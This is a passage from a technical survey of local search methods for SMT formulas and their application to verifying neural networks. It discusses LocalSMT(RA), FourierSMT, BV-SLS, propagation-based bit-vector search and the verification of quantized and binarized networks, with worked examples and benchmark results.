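Finally, the program compares scores. No single move of b, c or d repairs more than one clause, so the best moves are the four values of a that repair both. LocalSMT(RA) breaks the tie by keeping the values with the smallest denominator, −3 and 4, and then choosing the one with the smallest absolute value, −3. Setting a to −3 makes 2a − c equal to −6 and a − d equal to −3, so the formula is satisfied after one move.

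In a trial on 100 formulas, Li and Cai found that several moves tied for best at 61.2% of the steps. They prefer simple numbers partly because exact arithmetic slows down as denominators grow.

The rest of the program resembles LS-LIA. It alternates between a real mode and a Boolean mode. When no move improves the score, it raises the weights of false clauses, then draws three candidate moves at random and makes the best of them. It does not use a distance score.

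### Results on standard formulas

Li and Cai tested LocalSMT(RA) on the SMT-LIB collection with a limit of 20 minutes per formula. They excluded formulas known to be unsatisfiable, because the program cannot prove unsatisfiability, and kept those that were satisfiable or of unknown status. The comparison therefore does not measure complete solvers' ability to prove formulas unsatisfiable.

LocalSMT(RA) solved the most of the 979 multi-linear formulas, with 891 against 865 for cvc5 and 772 for Z3. Its lead was larger with a one-second limit, when it solved 733 and the best complete solver solved 595. Li and Cai attribute this lead to the heavy algebra that complete solvers need when variables multiply each other, whereas a critical move stays easy to compute.

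Network formulas are linear, however, and on linear formulas LocalSMT(RA) came last. It solved 900 out of 1,044, while Yices solved 995, OpenSMT 992, Z3 966 and cvc5 954. Even 900 flatters it somewhat, because 573 of the formulas belong to families that all five programs solved completely. The differences come from the other eight families:

| Family | Formulas | Solved by the best complete solver | Solved by LocalSMT(RA) |
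|---|---|---|---|
| 2017-Heizmann | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| LassoRanker | 271 | 265 | 240 |
| uart | 36 | 36 | 30 |
| TM | 24 | 24 | 11 |
| 2019-ezsmt | 84 | 62 | 35 |
| miplib | 22 | 15 | 4 |
| latendresse | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| tropical-matrix | 10 | 6 | 0 |

Li and Cai give two possible reasons for the poor result. More than half of the linear formulas contain true/false variables, compared with 3.4% of the multi-linear ones. The program may also be unable to reach some solutions because it tries only a few candidate values.

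LocalSMT(RA) did outperform WalkSMT, an older program that searches over truth values and leaves the numbers to a theory solver. It solved 179 of 225 formulas, while the better version of WalkSMT solved 149, although Li and Cai copied the WalkSMT figures from its original paper instead of rerunning it. None of these results involves a neural network, so the example below applies the method to one by hand.

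### One variable at a time on the small network

In the formula for the small network from the previous section, every neuron has its own variables. The query is whether some input in the square gives y > 1.5. LocalSMT(RA) starts with every real variable at 0. These values match what the network computes for the input (0, 0), and every constraint holds except y > 1.5.

The obvious repair is to raise y, either to 1.5 + δ or to the next whole number, 2. The tie-breaking rule favors 2.

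| Move | Constraints it repairs | Constraints false afterwards | Number false |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | y > 1.5 | 1 |
| y = 2 | y > 1.5 | y = a1 − a2 | 1 |
| a1 = 2 | y = a1 − a2 | a1 ≤ 0 or a1 ≤ z1 | 1 |
| z1 = 2 | a1 ≤ 0 or a1 ≤ z1 | z1 = x1 + x2 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | none | z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 | 2 |
| x1 = 1 | both equations | none | 0 |

Each of the first three moves repairs one constraint and breaks the next. These moves shift the error from the output towards the inputs without shrinking it, and the plain count of false constraints does not fall. Setting x2 to 1 then raises the count, because it leaves z1 = x1 + x2 false (2 is not 0 + 1) and also breaks z2 = x1 − x2. Only the last move, x1 = 1, lowers the count, and it solves the whole formula.

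The fourth move in the table is not a critical move. To repair z1 = x1 + x2 by changing x2 alone, the search would have to set x2 to 2, which is outside the permitted square and breaks both the bound on x2 and the equation for z2. The fourth move stops at the edge of the square instead, and the rules described so far would not produce it.

Clause weights get the search through the first three moves. Suppose that all weights start at 1 and the program raises the weight of the false clause each time it is stuck. After y = 2, moving y back would falsify the clause y > 1.5, which now has weight 2, so the search goes on to a1 and then to z1. At the fourth move, however, three critical moves tie with a score of 0: x1 = 2, x2 = 2 and z1 = 0. If LocalSMT(RA) draws all three, it picks z1 = 0 because it prefers small absolute values, and this undoes the move it has just made. LS-LIA's short memory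 would forbid that and force the search out of the square. The search can still reach the solution from there, but by a longer route.

No single-variable move would have helped at the start. Only one constraint is false, so an improving move has to satisfy the entire formula. Any input with y > 1.5 has both x1 and x2 above 0.5, and z1, a1 and y must then be above 0 as well. An improving move must therefore change at least five variables at once.

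Chains of equations are hard for a search that changes one variable at a time. An inequality usually leaves some slack, so a variable can move a little without breaking it, but any change to one variable in an equation breaks it unless another variable changes by exactly the right amount. In a network, the neurons link these equations end to end.

The effect grows with network size. In the digit classifier from the previous section, every pixel appears in all 100 first-layer equations. If an assignment matches a run of the network, changing one pixel makes all 100 equations false, so the move scores about −100. The search then has to update up to 410 other variables in separate moves, whereas running the network forward updates them all in one pass.

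Density also makes an optimization that these programs rely on less effective. *Efficient Local Search for Nonlinear Real Arithmetic* describes a program that stores the scores of possible moves and, after a variable changes, recomputes them only for variables that share a clause with it. Without this optimization, the program usually took 2 to 10 times as long on a given formula. In the classifier, every pixel shares 100 clauses with every other pixel, so changing one pixel means recomputing the scores for all of them.

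### Moving two variables, or loosening the equations

If single moves are too small, one might change two variables together. He, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Local Search Algorithm for MaxSMT(LIA)*, do this for whole numbers. Their example has three constraints,

a − b ≤ −2, b − c ≤ 1 and c − a ≤ 1,

with everything at 0. Only the first is false. Setting b to 2 repairs it but breaks the second, and setting a to −2 repairs it but breaks the third. Setting b to 2 and c to 1 at the same time satisfies all three.

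Their method finds such pairs by starting from a critical move, looking for clauses that the move would break, and computing a second move that keeps one of those clauses true. It prioritizes constraints that hold with no slack, which He and colleagues call fragile. Adding these pairs to LS-LIA let it solve 20 more formulas in each of two categories.

On the small network, a pair of moves only moves the error two constraints along instead of one, although network formulas seem suited to the method because a true equation is always fragile in both directions. From the all-zero start, the search could set y and a1 to 2 together, which repairs y > 1.5 but breaks the ReLU constraint on a1, for no net gain. Later, when only z1 = x1 + x2 is false, setting both x1 and x2 to 1 would satisfy the whole formula. The method does not generate this pair because the first move of a pair is a full critical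 move, which sets x1 or x2 to 2.

Longer combinations quickly require more computation, because k variables in the false clauses give on the order of k² pairs and k³ triples. He and colleagues tried triples and concluded that pairs were the better trade-off.

Another option is to loosen the equations temporarily. When an equation would force a variable to be irrational or a fraction with a large denominator, *Efficient Local Search for Nonlinear Real Arithmetic* replaces p = 0 with −0.0001 < p < 0.0001. Once the search satisfies the loosened formula, the program restores the equations and looks for an exact solution nearby. On a family of 492 formulas with many nonlinear equations, this raised the number solved from 211 to 304.

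Awkward fractions would arise in networks too, although they don't appear in the small network because its weights are all 1 or −1. To solve a neuron's equation for one pixel, the search divides by a weight, and a 32-bit weight is a fraction whose numerator can have 24 bits. After a few such moves, the denominators can be enormous. Loosening the equations would help, and finding a nearby exact solution is easier for a network than for most formulas, because one can keep the inputs, run the network on them, and check the output. But the variables would still be chained together, since a band of width 0.0002 gives z1 almost no room to move before x1 and x2 have to change too.

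Substitution is more effective. Before the search starts, the same program eliminates any variable that an equation defines in terms of at most two others. This would remove all three equations of the small network but none of those in the classifier's first layer, where each equation has 784 pixels on the right-hand side. Later sections describe two other remedies: minimizing the sum of infeasibilities with a linear solver, and projecting all the variables onto the equations together.

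### Searching over the inputs only

Substituting every neuron away, as in the previous section, leaves only x1 and x2 free and removes the chain of equations. But at (0, 0), the constraint y > 1.5 is false and has no critical move, because no change to a single input within the square makes it true. Changing x1 alone leaves y at 0, because both ReLUs rise together and cancel. Changing x2 alone makes y equal to x2, which can't exceed 1.

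The best first step is x2 = 1, which raises y from 0 to 1. But y > 1.5 is still false, so the number of false constraints doesn't change, just as it wouldn't with x2 = −1, which lowers y to −1. The search needs a score that measures how far the constraint is from holding. LS-LIA has one such score, and *A Hybrid SMT-NRA Solver* (2025) uses another for polynomials over the real numbers. The latter gives a false constraint p > 0 or p < 0 the distance |p| + δ, where the small constant δ ensures that a false strict inequality never has distance zero. If we ignore δ, the move x2 = 1 reduces the distance from 1.5 to 0.5. Setting x1 to 1 then gives y = 2, and the search ends after two moves instead of five.

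A distance score would be much less useful on the formula with separate neuron variables. LS-LIA's version gives every false equation a distance of 1, so the move x2 = 1 halves the error in z1 = x1 + x2 without reducing that equation's distance. A score based on the size of the error would fall for that equation, but the move adds the same amount of error to z2 = x1 − x2, so the total stays at 2.

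Even when the search can change only the inputs, distance doesn't always guide it. At (−0.5, 0), as at (−1, 0) in the first section, both ReLUs are inactive, so a small change to the input leaves y at 0 and the distance to y > 1.5 unchanged. The gradient of y with respect to the input is zero. Both ReLUs are inactive wherever x1 < −|x2|, so this plateau is a triangle that covers a quarter of the square.

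Gradient ascent can also reach the plateau from outside. Where only the second ReLU is active, y is x2 − x1, which rises fastest when x1 falls and x2 rises by the same amount. These moves leave z1 = x1 + x2 unchanged and negative, so the first ReLU stays inactive. The climb ends when z2 reaches 0, at the edge of the flat triangle. For instance, a climb from (0.2, −0.8) ends at (−0.3, −0.3). The region where only the second ReLU is active covers another quarter of the square, so with small steps, gradient ascent fails from half of all starting points. From the other half it reaches the corner (1, 1). Random restarts solve the problem easily here, since each has an even chance of success.

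Large one-variable moves do better on this example. From (−0.5, 0), setting x2 to 1 crosses the flat region and raises y to 0.5, and setting x1 to 1 then gives the counterexample. The same two moves succeed from every point in the square. However, the search has to try values far from the current one, and it can't get them from critical moves because none exist at (−0.5, 0).

*Efficient Local Search for Nonlinear Real Arithmetic* addresses the same situation with polynomials, where no single move satisfies a constraint such as x² + y² < 1 from x = 2, y = 3. The program tries several values for one variable, including the next whole number up and down, and gives priority to a value that makes a critical move available. This would also work at (−0.5, 0). Setting x2 to 1 makes y equal x1 + 1 for every permitted x1, so any permitted x1 above 0.5 then satisfies the constraint.

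In a larger network, an inactive ReLU removes only its own contribution to the slope. The gradient always vanishes if an entire hidden layer is inactive, but this is less likely with 100 neurons than with two. Losing only some contributions is harder to avoid, because the slope at a point reflects the ReLUs that are active there and leaves out those that a slightly larger change would switch on.

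Trying large moves also takes more computation as the number of inputs grows. The search must evaluate 1,568 candidate images for every move to test both ends of the interval for each of 784 pixels. But one backward pass through the network gives the slope for all of them.

### Smoothing the constraints

Plateaus arise partly because a constraint is either true or false. In *Continuous Optimization for Satisfiability Modulo Theories on Linear Real Arithmetic*, Cen, Ebler and Fong (2026) replace the jump between the two with a smooth curve and then follow gradients. Their program, FourierSMT, works on the formula itself, including its "or"s.

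The first stage turns the formula into a function. A true constraint counts as −1 and a false one as +1, and each clause becomes a polynomial in these values. For an "or" of two constraints with values d1 and d2, the polynomial is

(d1 + d2 + d1·d2 − 1) / 2,

which is +1 if both constraints are false and −1 otherwise. The objective is the weighted sum of these polynomials over all clauses. True/false variables may take any value between −1 and 1 during the search. Cen and colleagues prove that the formula is satisfiable if and only if the minimum of the objective equals minus the sum of the weights, which is the value it takes when every clause is true.

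This function is still flat almost everywhere in the numeric variables, because a small change rarely makes a constraint true or false. FourierSMT therefore replaces each constraint's value with its average over random Gaussian noise around the current point. For a linear constraint q·v ≤ k, where v is the vector of numeric variables, the average is

erf( (q·v − k) / (√2 · ‖q‖ · σ) ),

where σ is the width of the noise and erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Take a1 ≤ z1, one half of the "or" in the first ReLU. With σ = 1, its value is 0.84 when a1 exceeds z1 by 2, and 0.52 when the gap is 1, so the slope tells the search to narrow the gap. With σ = 0.1, both values are indistinguishable from 1 and the slope has all but disappeared.

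The choice of σ is thus a compromise. On a small example, Cen and colleagues found that a large σ led slowly to the global minimum, while a small one converged quickly on a nearby local minimum. Their program starts with a large σ and reduces it in stages, which they call annealing. It also raises the weights of clauses that stay false, much as LS-LIA does.

The polynomial for a clause with n true/false variables and k constraints can have 2^(n+k) terms when written out. FourierSMT avoids writing it out by computing the average on a decision diagram, a graph that shares repeated parts of the calculation.

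After each gradient step, the program moves the point to the nearest one that satisfies all the clauses consisting of a single constraint. For the small network, these would be the bounds, all three equations, the requirement on y, and the conditions a1 ≥ 0, a1 ≥ z1, a2 ≥ 0 and a2 ≥ z2. The gradient steps would only have to handle the two "or"s. The chain of equations should therefore cause no trouble, since all the variables move together, but the ReLUs still would. Until its "or" holds, a1 can be larger than max(0, z1), as it can in the relaxed big-M form, and the gradient steps have to close the gap by pushing a1 towards either 0 or z1. If they push it towards the wrong phase, the search can settle in a local minimum.

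After the search, FourierSMT rounds the true/false variables to −1 or 1 and evaluates the unsmoothed objective. It returns "sat" if every clause is true and "unknown" otherwise, even if the formula is unsatisfiable. The theorem about the minimum doesn't change this, because gradient descent may stop at a local minimum and can't rule out a lower one. A second theorem states that the unsmoothed objective has no local optimum in the interior of the search region. But the boundary of that region comes from the true/false variables, so the theorem is of little use for a ReLU network in disjunctive form, which has no such variables.

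Cen and colleagues tested FourierSMT on random formulas and on two practical problems, scheduling jobs and placing components on a chip. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, it solved all 100 random formulas, while seven other solvers together solved 50. That comparison depends heavily on the encoding, because FourierSMT handles constraints such as "at most k of these are true" directly, whereas the other solvers received long lists of clauses, more than 100,000 in some cases.

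The scheduling and placement tests are fairer, because every solver worked on the same encoding. Cen and colleagues scored each solver by its average time, counting a failure as 2,000 seconds. FourierSMT's average was 6.3 times lower than the next best solver's on scheduling and 3.2 times lower on placement, with most of the advantage on the largest problems. However, FourierSMT ran on GPUs, while the other solvers ran on CPUs with up to 64 threads. In a separate test on the random formulas, the GPU computed gradients up to 6.7 times faster than the CPU, so the hardware may account for much of the lead.

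Neither problem closely resembles a network. A typical scheduling constraint requires one job to start after another has finished, and involves two numeric variables with coefficients of 1 and −1. Each equation in the first layer of the digit classifier involves 785 variables and 784 different weights. FourierSMT would have to solve an optimization problem over all 1,194 of the classifier's variables after every gradient step to keep such equations true. Cen and colleagues report no test on a neural network, so their results don't show how long this would take.

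## How does local search work on bit-vectors and quantized networks?

An 8-bit variable has only 256 values, so a search over bit-vectors does not have to choose among infinitely many numbers. The solvers in this section also compute every intermediate value from the inputs. If the formula has no separate variables for the neurons, or the solver substitutes them away first, changing a pixel updates all the neurons that depend on it, and no chain of violated equations builds up. However, the search has to handle wrap-around, rounding and clamping.

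The standard way to solve a bit-vector formula is bit-blasting, which replaces each operation with a circuit of logic gates and passes the result to a SAT solver. The circuits grow quickly with the width of the numbers. In examples from *Tackling Scalability Issues in Bit-Vector Reasoning* (Niemetz, 2024), a multiplier needs 6 and-gates for 2-bit numbers, 198 for 8-bit and 902 for 16-bit. Local search avoids these circuits by working directly on the numbers.

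### Scoring bit-vector constraints

Fröhlich, Biere and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic Local Search for Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, give every constraint a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it holds. For n-bit values s and t, the rules are:

- A false equation s = t scores c·(1 − h/n), where h is the number of bit positions in which s and t differ.
- A false inequality s ≤ t scores c·(1 − (s − t)/2^n), so the score drops as the excess grows.
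- An "and" scores the average of its parts, and an "or" scores the highest of them.

The constant c, which was 0.5 in their experiments, separates false constraints from true ones.

The first two rules measure distance differently. The rule for equations counts differing bits, while the rule for inequalities uses numerical distance. The numbers 7 and 8 are neighbours, but 0111 and 1000 differ in all four bits, so the equation 7 = 8 scores 0. The equation 0 = 8 scores 0.375 because only one bit differs. Network specifications mostly compare outputs with inequalities, so they mostly use numerical distance, which suits them better.

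In BV-SLS, a move flips one bit of a variable, flips all its bits, adds 1, or subtracts 1, so an n-bit variable has n + 3 moves. The program picks one false top-level constraint, with a preference for those that are nearly true, and tries every move on every variable in it. It makes the move with the best total score if that improves the current total. Otherwise, it usually raises the weights of the false constraints and then gives one variable a random value.

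The four-bit version of the small network makes a convenient test. Its stored inputs X1 and X2 run from −4 to 4, the query is Y > 6, and wrap-around leaves (3, 4) as the only counterexample. From (0, 0), the search gets there in three single-bit flips:

| X1 | X2 | Y | Score of "Y > 6" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 |

The larger moves help when a carry runs through many bits. Going from 7 to 8 takes four bit flips but only one increment. Fröhlich and colleagues' own example, x + 1 = y − 1 with both variables starting at zero, doesn't work. They count n − 1 single-bit flips against two larger moves, but flipping the second-lowest bit of y sets y to 2 and solves the equation at once.

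BV-SLS was compared with Z3, which used bit-blasting, and with seven local search programs that ran on the bit-blasted formulas. One test set came from SMT-LIB and the other, SAGE2, from a Microsoft tool that generates test inputs for software. Each program had 20 minutes per formula.

| Method | SMT-LIB (7,498 formulas) | SAGE2 (8,017 formulas) |
|---|---|---|
| Z3, bit-blasting | 7,173 | 5,821 |
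| BV-SLS | 6,172 | 3,719 |
| Best local search on the bit-blasted formula | 5,409 | 143 |

Local search did much better on SAGE2 when it worked on whole bit-vectors instead of separate bits. Bit-blasting with a complete SAT solver still outperformed it on both benchmark sets, even though Fröhlich and colleagues had removed the formulas that Z3 could prove unsatisfiable.

### Pushing a target value back to an input

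BV-SLS has to try a move before it can score it. Niemetz, Preiner and Biere (2016), in *Precise and Complete Propagation Based Local Search for Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, replaced this trial and error with a calculation that runs backwards through the formula:

1. The formula is false, so make "true" the target value of its output.
2. Pick one operand of the operation that produces the output, and calculate a value of that operand that could produce the target.
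3. Make this value the operand's own target, and repeat step 2 until the path reaches an input.
4. Give the input its new value and recompute everything that depends on it. If the formula is still false, return to step 1.

Niemetz (2017), in *Bit-Precise Reasoning Beyond Bit-Blasting*, gives the rules for step 2. An inverse value produces the target while the other operand keeps its current value. A consistent value produces the target for at least one value of the other operand, which may then have to change in a later pass. Niemetz calls an operand essential if the target can't be reached without changing it. For example, if a product has to become 2 and one factor is 0, no value of the other factor will help, so the path must go to the 0. When no operand is essential, or several are, the program picks at random.

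A neuron might compute Z = 3·X1 + 5·X2 in 8-bit arithmetic, which works modulo 256. With X1 = 4 and X2 = 2, Z is 12 + 10 = 22. In this example, the target value for Z is 40.

An addition always has exactly one inverse value, the target minus the other operand. If the path goes to the first product, 3·X1 has to become 40 − 10 = 30. If it goes to the second, 5·X2 has to become 40 − 12 = 28.

Multiplication by an odd weight also has exactly one inverse value. Since 3 × 171 = 513, which is 1 modulo 256, multiplying by 171 undoes multiplying by 3. 30 × 171 is 10 modulo 256, so X1 becomes 10 and Z becomes 30 + 10 = 40, as required. For the weight 5, multiplying by 205 undoes the multiplication, and 28 × 205 is 108 modulo 256. Setting X2 to 108 works because 5 × 108 = 540, which wraps to 28. But if X2 has to stay between 0 and 15, 108 is out of range, and no value in the range gives 28.

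With an even weight, an inverse value may not exist. The product 6·X is always even, so it can never equal 31, but it equals 30 when X is 5 or 133. In general, if 2^k is the largest power of two that divides the weight, an inverse value exists only if the last k bits of the target are 0, and then 2^k different inputs produce the target.

On the four-bit network, a pass from (0, 0) could start with the requirement that Y exceed 6. The only such value in four signed bits is 7, which requires A1 = 7, then Z1 = 7, and then X2 = 7. The output is now right, but X2 exceeds its upper limit of 4, because the backward calculation is exact for one constraint at a time and ignores the others. The next pass corrects X2 by choosing one of the 13 values from −8 to 4 at random. If it picks 4, another pass needs Z1 = 7 again and calculates X1 = 7 − 4 = 3, which gives the counterexample. Any other pick leads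 to further passes.

On 16,436 formulas with a limit of 10 seconds, Niemetz found that propagation solved 8,094, a reimplementation of the score-based search solved 7,560, and bit-blasting solved 10,072. But propagation was at least ten times faster than bit-blasting on about 2,650 formulas, which suggested running it briefly first. With a limit of 10,000 propagation steps followed by bit-blasting, the solver Boolector solved 52 more formulas in 20 minutes than with bit-blasting alone. The propagation stage wasted a total of 10,316 seconds on 21,172 unsatisfiable formulas, but saved more than 116,000 seconds on the satisfiable ones.

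### What "complete" means here

Niemetz and colleagues call their method complete, meaning that if the formula has a solution, some sequence of permitted choices leads to it from any starting point. The usual technical name is "probabilistically approximately complete", which means that the chance of having found an existing solution approaches 1 as the run gets longer. The method is not complete in the usual sense for SMT solvers because, like other local search, it can't answer unsat.

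The proof assumes a known solution and uses it to guide every choice. The search starts at the output, which is false and should be true. Whenever an operation's value differs from its value in the solution, at least one of its operands must differ too. The search can choose such an operand and give it the solution's value, because that value is consistent. Repeating this step leads to an input that was wrong, which the search then corrects. Each pass corrects one more input, so a perfectly guided search on a 784-pixel image needs at most 784 passes. A real search has no such guide, and the proof gives no useful limit on how long it will take.

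The proof needs consistent values as well as inverse ones. Niemetz gives the 2-bit formula v + (v + 2) = 0, whose solutions are 1 and 3. The inverse rule assumes that the other operand stays fixed, but v appears in both. If v is 0, the rule changes it to 2 whichever path the search takes, and then back to 0. If the search instead chooses 3 for v + 2, a consistent value that is not an inverse one, v becomes 1, which solves the formula.

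This pattern occurs on a large scale in networks. In the digit classifier, each pixel feeds 100 first-layer neurons, so changing a pixel to give one neuron its target value also alters up to 99 others. The tested program favored inverse values over consistent ones by 99 to 1, so this kind of escape is rare.

### Known bits and Bitwuzla

The 2016 method can choose target values that an operand can never take. For example, the lowest bit of x & 1110 is always 0, but the method may still give this expression an odd target. *Ternary Propagation-Based Local Search for more Bit-Precise Reasoning* (Niemetz, 2020) therefore marks each bit as 0, 1 or undetermined and rejects targets that contradict the known bits. If an operand has no consistent value, the search abandons the path and starts again from the output. To find the known bits, the program translates the formula into gates and simplifies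 them, so it still does part of the bit-blasting.

A second improvement narrows the candidate values for repairing an inequality by using other inequalities that currently hold. In the four-bit example, repairing X2 ≤ 4 while keeping −4 ≤ X2 true would cut the candidates from 13 to 9.

Niemetz tested these changes on 14,382 satisfiable formulas, with 20 random seeds and a limit of 60 seconds. The median number solved started at roughly 10,000, rose by 120 with known bits, and rose by more than another 400 with the narrower ranges. The rules for when a value exists are complicated, and automatic checks at widths up to 65 bits confirmed 2,867 of 3,575 cases. A mistake in a rule could make the search miss solutions, but it could not produce a false sat answer.

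This method is now part of Bitwuzla, the successor to Boolector. Niemetz and Preiner (2023), in *Local Search for Bit-Precise Reasoning and Beyond*, list three modes for its bit-vector solver: bit-blasting only, local search only, and a combination. They tested all 41,713 bit-vector formulas in SMT-LIB with a combination that runs local search first and then bit-blasting. The benefit depended heavily on the SAT solver used for bit-blasting. Adding local search made Bitwuzla at least ten times faster on 1,882 formulas with the older Lingeling, but on 46 with CaDiCaL, now the default.

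In a 2024 talk, Niemetz still described bit-blasting as the best-performing approach and local search as a complement to it. She said the main obstacle for local search is the number of candidate values, which grows with the bit-width. She reported that bit-blasting also has difficulties from 32 bits upwards. Quantized networks mostly stay below that width, since even the classifier's first-layer sums fit into 25 bits. Their weights are also constants, which simplifies the multiplier circuits. Their formulas are large because they contain many multiplications, not because the numbers are wide. Local search beats bit-blasting on some other formulas, but those results may therefore not carry over to networks.

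### A quantized neuron, step by step

None of the experiments above tested a neural network separately. What follows is an analysis of how the propagation rules would behave on one.

A first-layer neuron of the digit classifier has signed 8-bit weights and takes pixels from 0 to 127. It multiplies each of the 784 pixels by its weight, sums the products, a bias, and 64 for rounding, shifts the result right by seven places, and clamps it to the range from 0 to 127.

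| Step | Calculating backwards from a target | What the step loses |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by an odd weight | One value modulo 2^25, usually outside the pixel's range | Nothing |
| Multiply by an even weight | Several values or none | The highest bits of the input |
| Add the products | One value for the chosen product, if the rest stay fixed | How the total divides among 784 products |
| Add the bias and 64 | Subtract them | Nothing |
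| Shift right by seven | Any of 128 sums | The lowest seven bits |
| Clamp | One value for targets from 1 to 126, a huge range for 0 and 127 | How far the value was outside the range |

Propagation has an advantage over gradients at the clamp. Suppose the shifted value is −20, so the neuron outputs 0, and its target is 5. The gradient is zero, as it is for any inactive ReLU. Propagation can choose the branch that passes the value through and set 5 as the new target, which takes the neuron directly from inactive to active. It could also choose the condition or a constant branch, in which case the pass would achieve less or nothing.

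The shift is also easy to undo. A shifted value of 5 means that the sum was between 640 and 767 before the shift, and between 576 and 703 before the 64 was added. All 128 of these sums are equally good, but the rule picks one, say 636, and passes only that number to the addition.

If the sum is currently −2,600, it has to rise by 3,236. The inverse rule assigns the entire rise to one product. But with a permitted change of 0.1, a pixel can move by only 12 levels, which shifts the sum by at most 1,536 even with the largest weight, 128 in size. At least three pixels therefore have to change in the right directions, and the rule for addition doesn't describe how to divide the rise among them.

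Even a smaller target would be hard to hit exactly. A pixel with a weight of 20 changes the sum in steps of 20, so it can easily reach one of 128 consecutive acceptable sums. It can reach one particular sum only if the required change is a multiple of 20, which is true of one number in 20. By choosing a single value at the shift, the search rules out the other 127 sums that would be acceptable at the addition. In her 2020 paper, Niemetz left extending ranges to every operator for future work.

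Many images would give the right sum. Each pixel can take at least 13 values, so there are at least 13^784 images, or about 10^873. The sum has at most 2^25 values, about 34 million, so on average more than 10^865 images share each sum. Most of them affect the other 99 neurons differently, and the target for one neuron contains no information about those effects.

The order of the additions also affects the search. Bit-vector addition takes two operands, so a program may write the sum as a chain that adds one product at a time. Starting from the output, the search chooses at each addition between the last product and the sum of all the earlier ones. If both choices are equally likely, half of all passes change the last pixel, a quarter change the one before it, and fewer than one in a million get past the last 20. Arranging the additions as a balanced tree gives every pixel a similar chance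 of being changed. The two formulas are equivalent modulo 2^25 and have the same counterexamples, but the search would behave very differently on them.

Known bits would help the search in some cases. For example, if the formula widens an unsigned 8-bit pixel to 25 bits by adding 17 leading zeros, the search can reject any wrap-around answer above 255 before trying it. Signed values are harder because their leading bits are copies of an unknown sign bit.

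Scores work better when the required change must be split among several pixels, because a score can improve even if one pixel covers only part of the distance. But the shift makes them less useful, because a change that moves the sum by 20 alters the neuron's output only about one time in six. The search must also compare 8,624 moves at every step, 11 for each of 784 eight-bit pixels. Each move changes 100 first-layer products and possibly everything after them, so one step can take about 96 million multiplications.

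### Verifying quantized networks

Researchers have mostly checked quantized networks with complete solvers. One reason to check the quantized network itself is that results for the original network may not carry over to it. *How Many Bits Does It Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) showed that a network can be robust at one bit width, vulnerable at a larger one and robust again at a still larger one.

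Sena shows the effect of rounding with a two-ReLU network, which can illustrate this. At the input (0.749, 0.498), the network's real-valued output is 2.745. Suppose the output must be at most 2.748 and the program rounds each input to the nearest available number.

| Binary digits after the point | Rounded input | Output | At most 2.748? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | yes |
| 2 to 7 | (0.75, 0.5) | 2.75 | no |
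| 8 | (0.75, 0.496) | 2.746 | yes |

Checking a quantized network at one bit width does not show whether the same property holds at another. Giacobbe and colleagues encoded the network's exact integer arithmetic as bit-vectors and used Boolector, with a SAT solver for the search. On a handwritten-digit classifier, they found that methods for real-valued networks often gave wrong answers about the quantized version, including both false robustness results and false attacks.

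Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, proved that checking a quantized network against a bit-vector specification is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The corresponding problem for real-valued ReLU networks is in NP. The hardness result doesn't apply when the bit-width is fixed and small. A counterexample for an 8-bit network is short, and one run of the network confirms it, so that problem is also in NP. The extra difficulty arises because formulas write bit-widths as numbers, so seven digits are enough to declare a variable with a million bits. Fröhlich and colleagues mention the same effect for bit-vector formulas in general, for which deciding satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete.

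The practical part of that work also used Boolector and a SAT solver. Henzinger and colleagues used interval bounds to remove impossible clamp cases and shorten the bit-vectors, and they avoided encoding the same multiplication twice. These changes made verification up to three orders of magnitude faster. Boolector included propagation-based local search at the time, but neither team reported using it on their networks.

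Sena works from the program code that runs the network instead of its mathematical description. His method adds the specification to the code as assumptions and assertions, and the software verifier ESBMC turns the result into a formula for an SMT solver. Interval analysis bounds each variable beforehand, and lookup tables replace curved activation functions. He tested the method on 52 cases and reports that it can verify networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour. The number of nonlinear functions affected the running time more than the network's architecture did.

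More recently, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, checked whether an attacker could make a network violate its specification by flipping bits in its stored parameters. They first computed bounds on the outputs, then used mixed-integer programming for cases the bounds left open. This is also complete reasoning rather than local search.

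### Binarized networks

Binarized networks are the extreme case, with weights and activations that are all −1 or 1. Computing a neuron's output then only requires counting. For example, a neuron with three inputs and the weights 1, −1 and 1 outputs 1 if at least two of the statements "x1 is 1", "x2 is −1" and "x3 is 1" are true. SAT solvers can handle such conditions exactly without arithmetic.

Narodytska and colleagues translated whole networks into true/false formulas this way and gave them to a complete SAT solver (*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). The translation needs many auxiliary variables for counting. Jia and Rinard changed the SAT solver MiniSat to handle "at least k of these" constraints directly (*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, 2020). They also trained networks with many zero weights, which makes the counts shorter.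 Together, these changes made verification ten to ten thousand times faster than earlier exact methods.

WalkSAT and its relatives accept the same formulas, but counting creates plateaus in the search. Flipping one input changes a neuron's count by 1, which changes its output only if the count was right at the threshold. For a neuron with 784 random inputs and a threshold at half of them, a flip changes the output about 3% of the time, so it changes about three outputs in a layer of 100 such neurons.

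The method closest to propagation-based search is an attack from *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2019). It chooses target activations for a late layer and works backwards, using a small integer program to find activations in the previous layer that produce them. Unlike a single propagation path, the integer program considers all of a layer's neurons together. The method scaled to larger networks than one integer program covering the whole network did, and it compared well with a simple gradient attack.

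## How does search handle floating-point arithmetic?

Because of rounding, a property proved for a real-valued network can fail in the floating-point version, as a later section shows. This is a good reason to search in floating-point arithmetic directly. Complete solvers usually bit-blast this arithmetic, which means translating it into Boolean formulas. The programs in this section instead run it on the processor and use only the results.

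### What a multiply-and-add costs in gates

A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign, an 8-bit exponent and a 24-bit significand, which holds the significant digits. The standard circuit for a floating-point operation splits each number into these parts, performs the operation, rounds the result and packs the parts together again (Brain, Schanda and Sun, 2019, *Building Better Bit-Blasting for Floating-Point Problems*).

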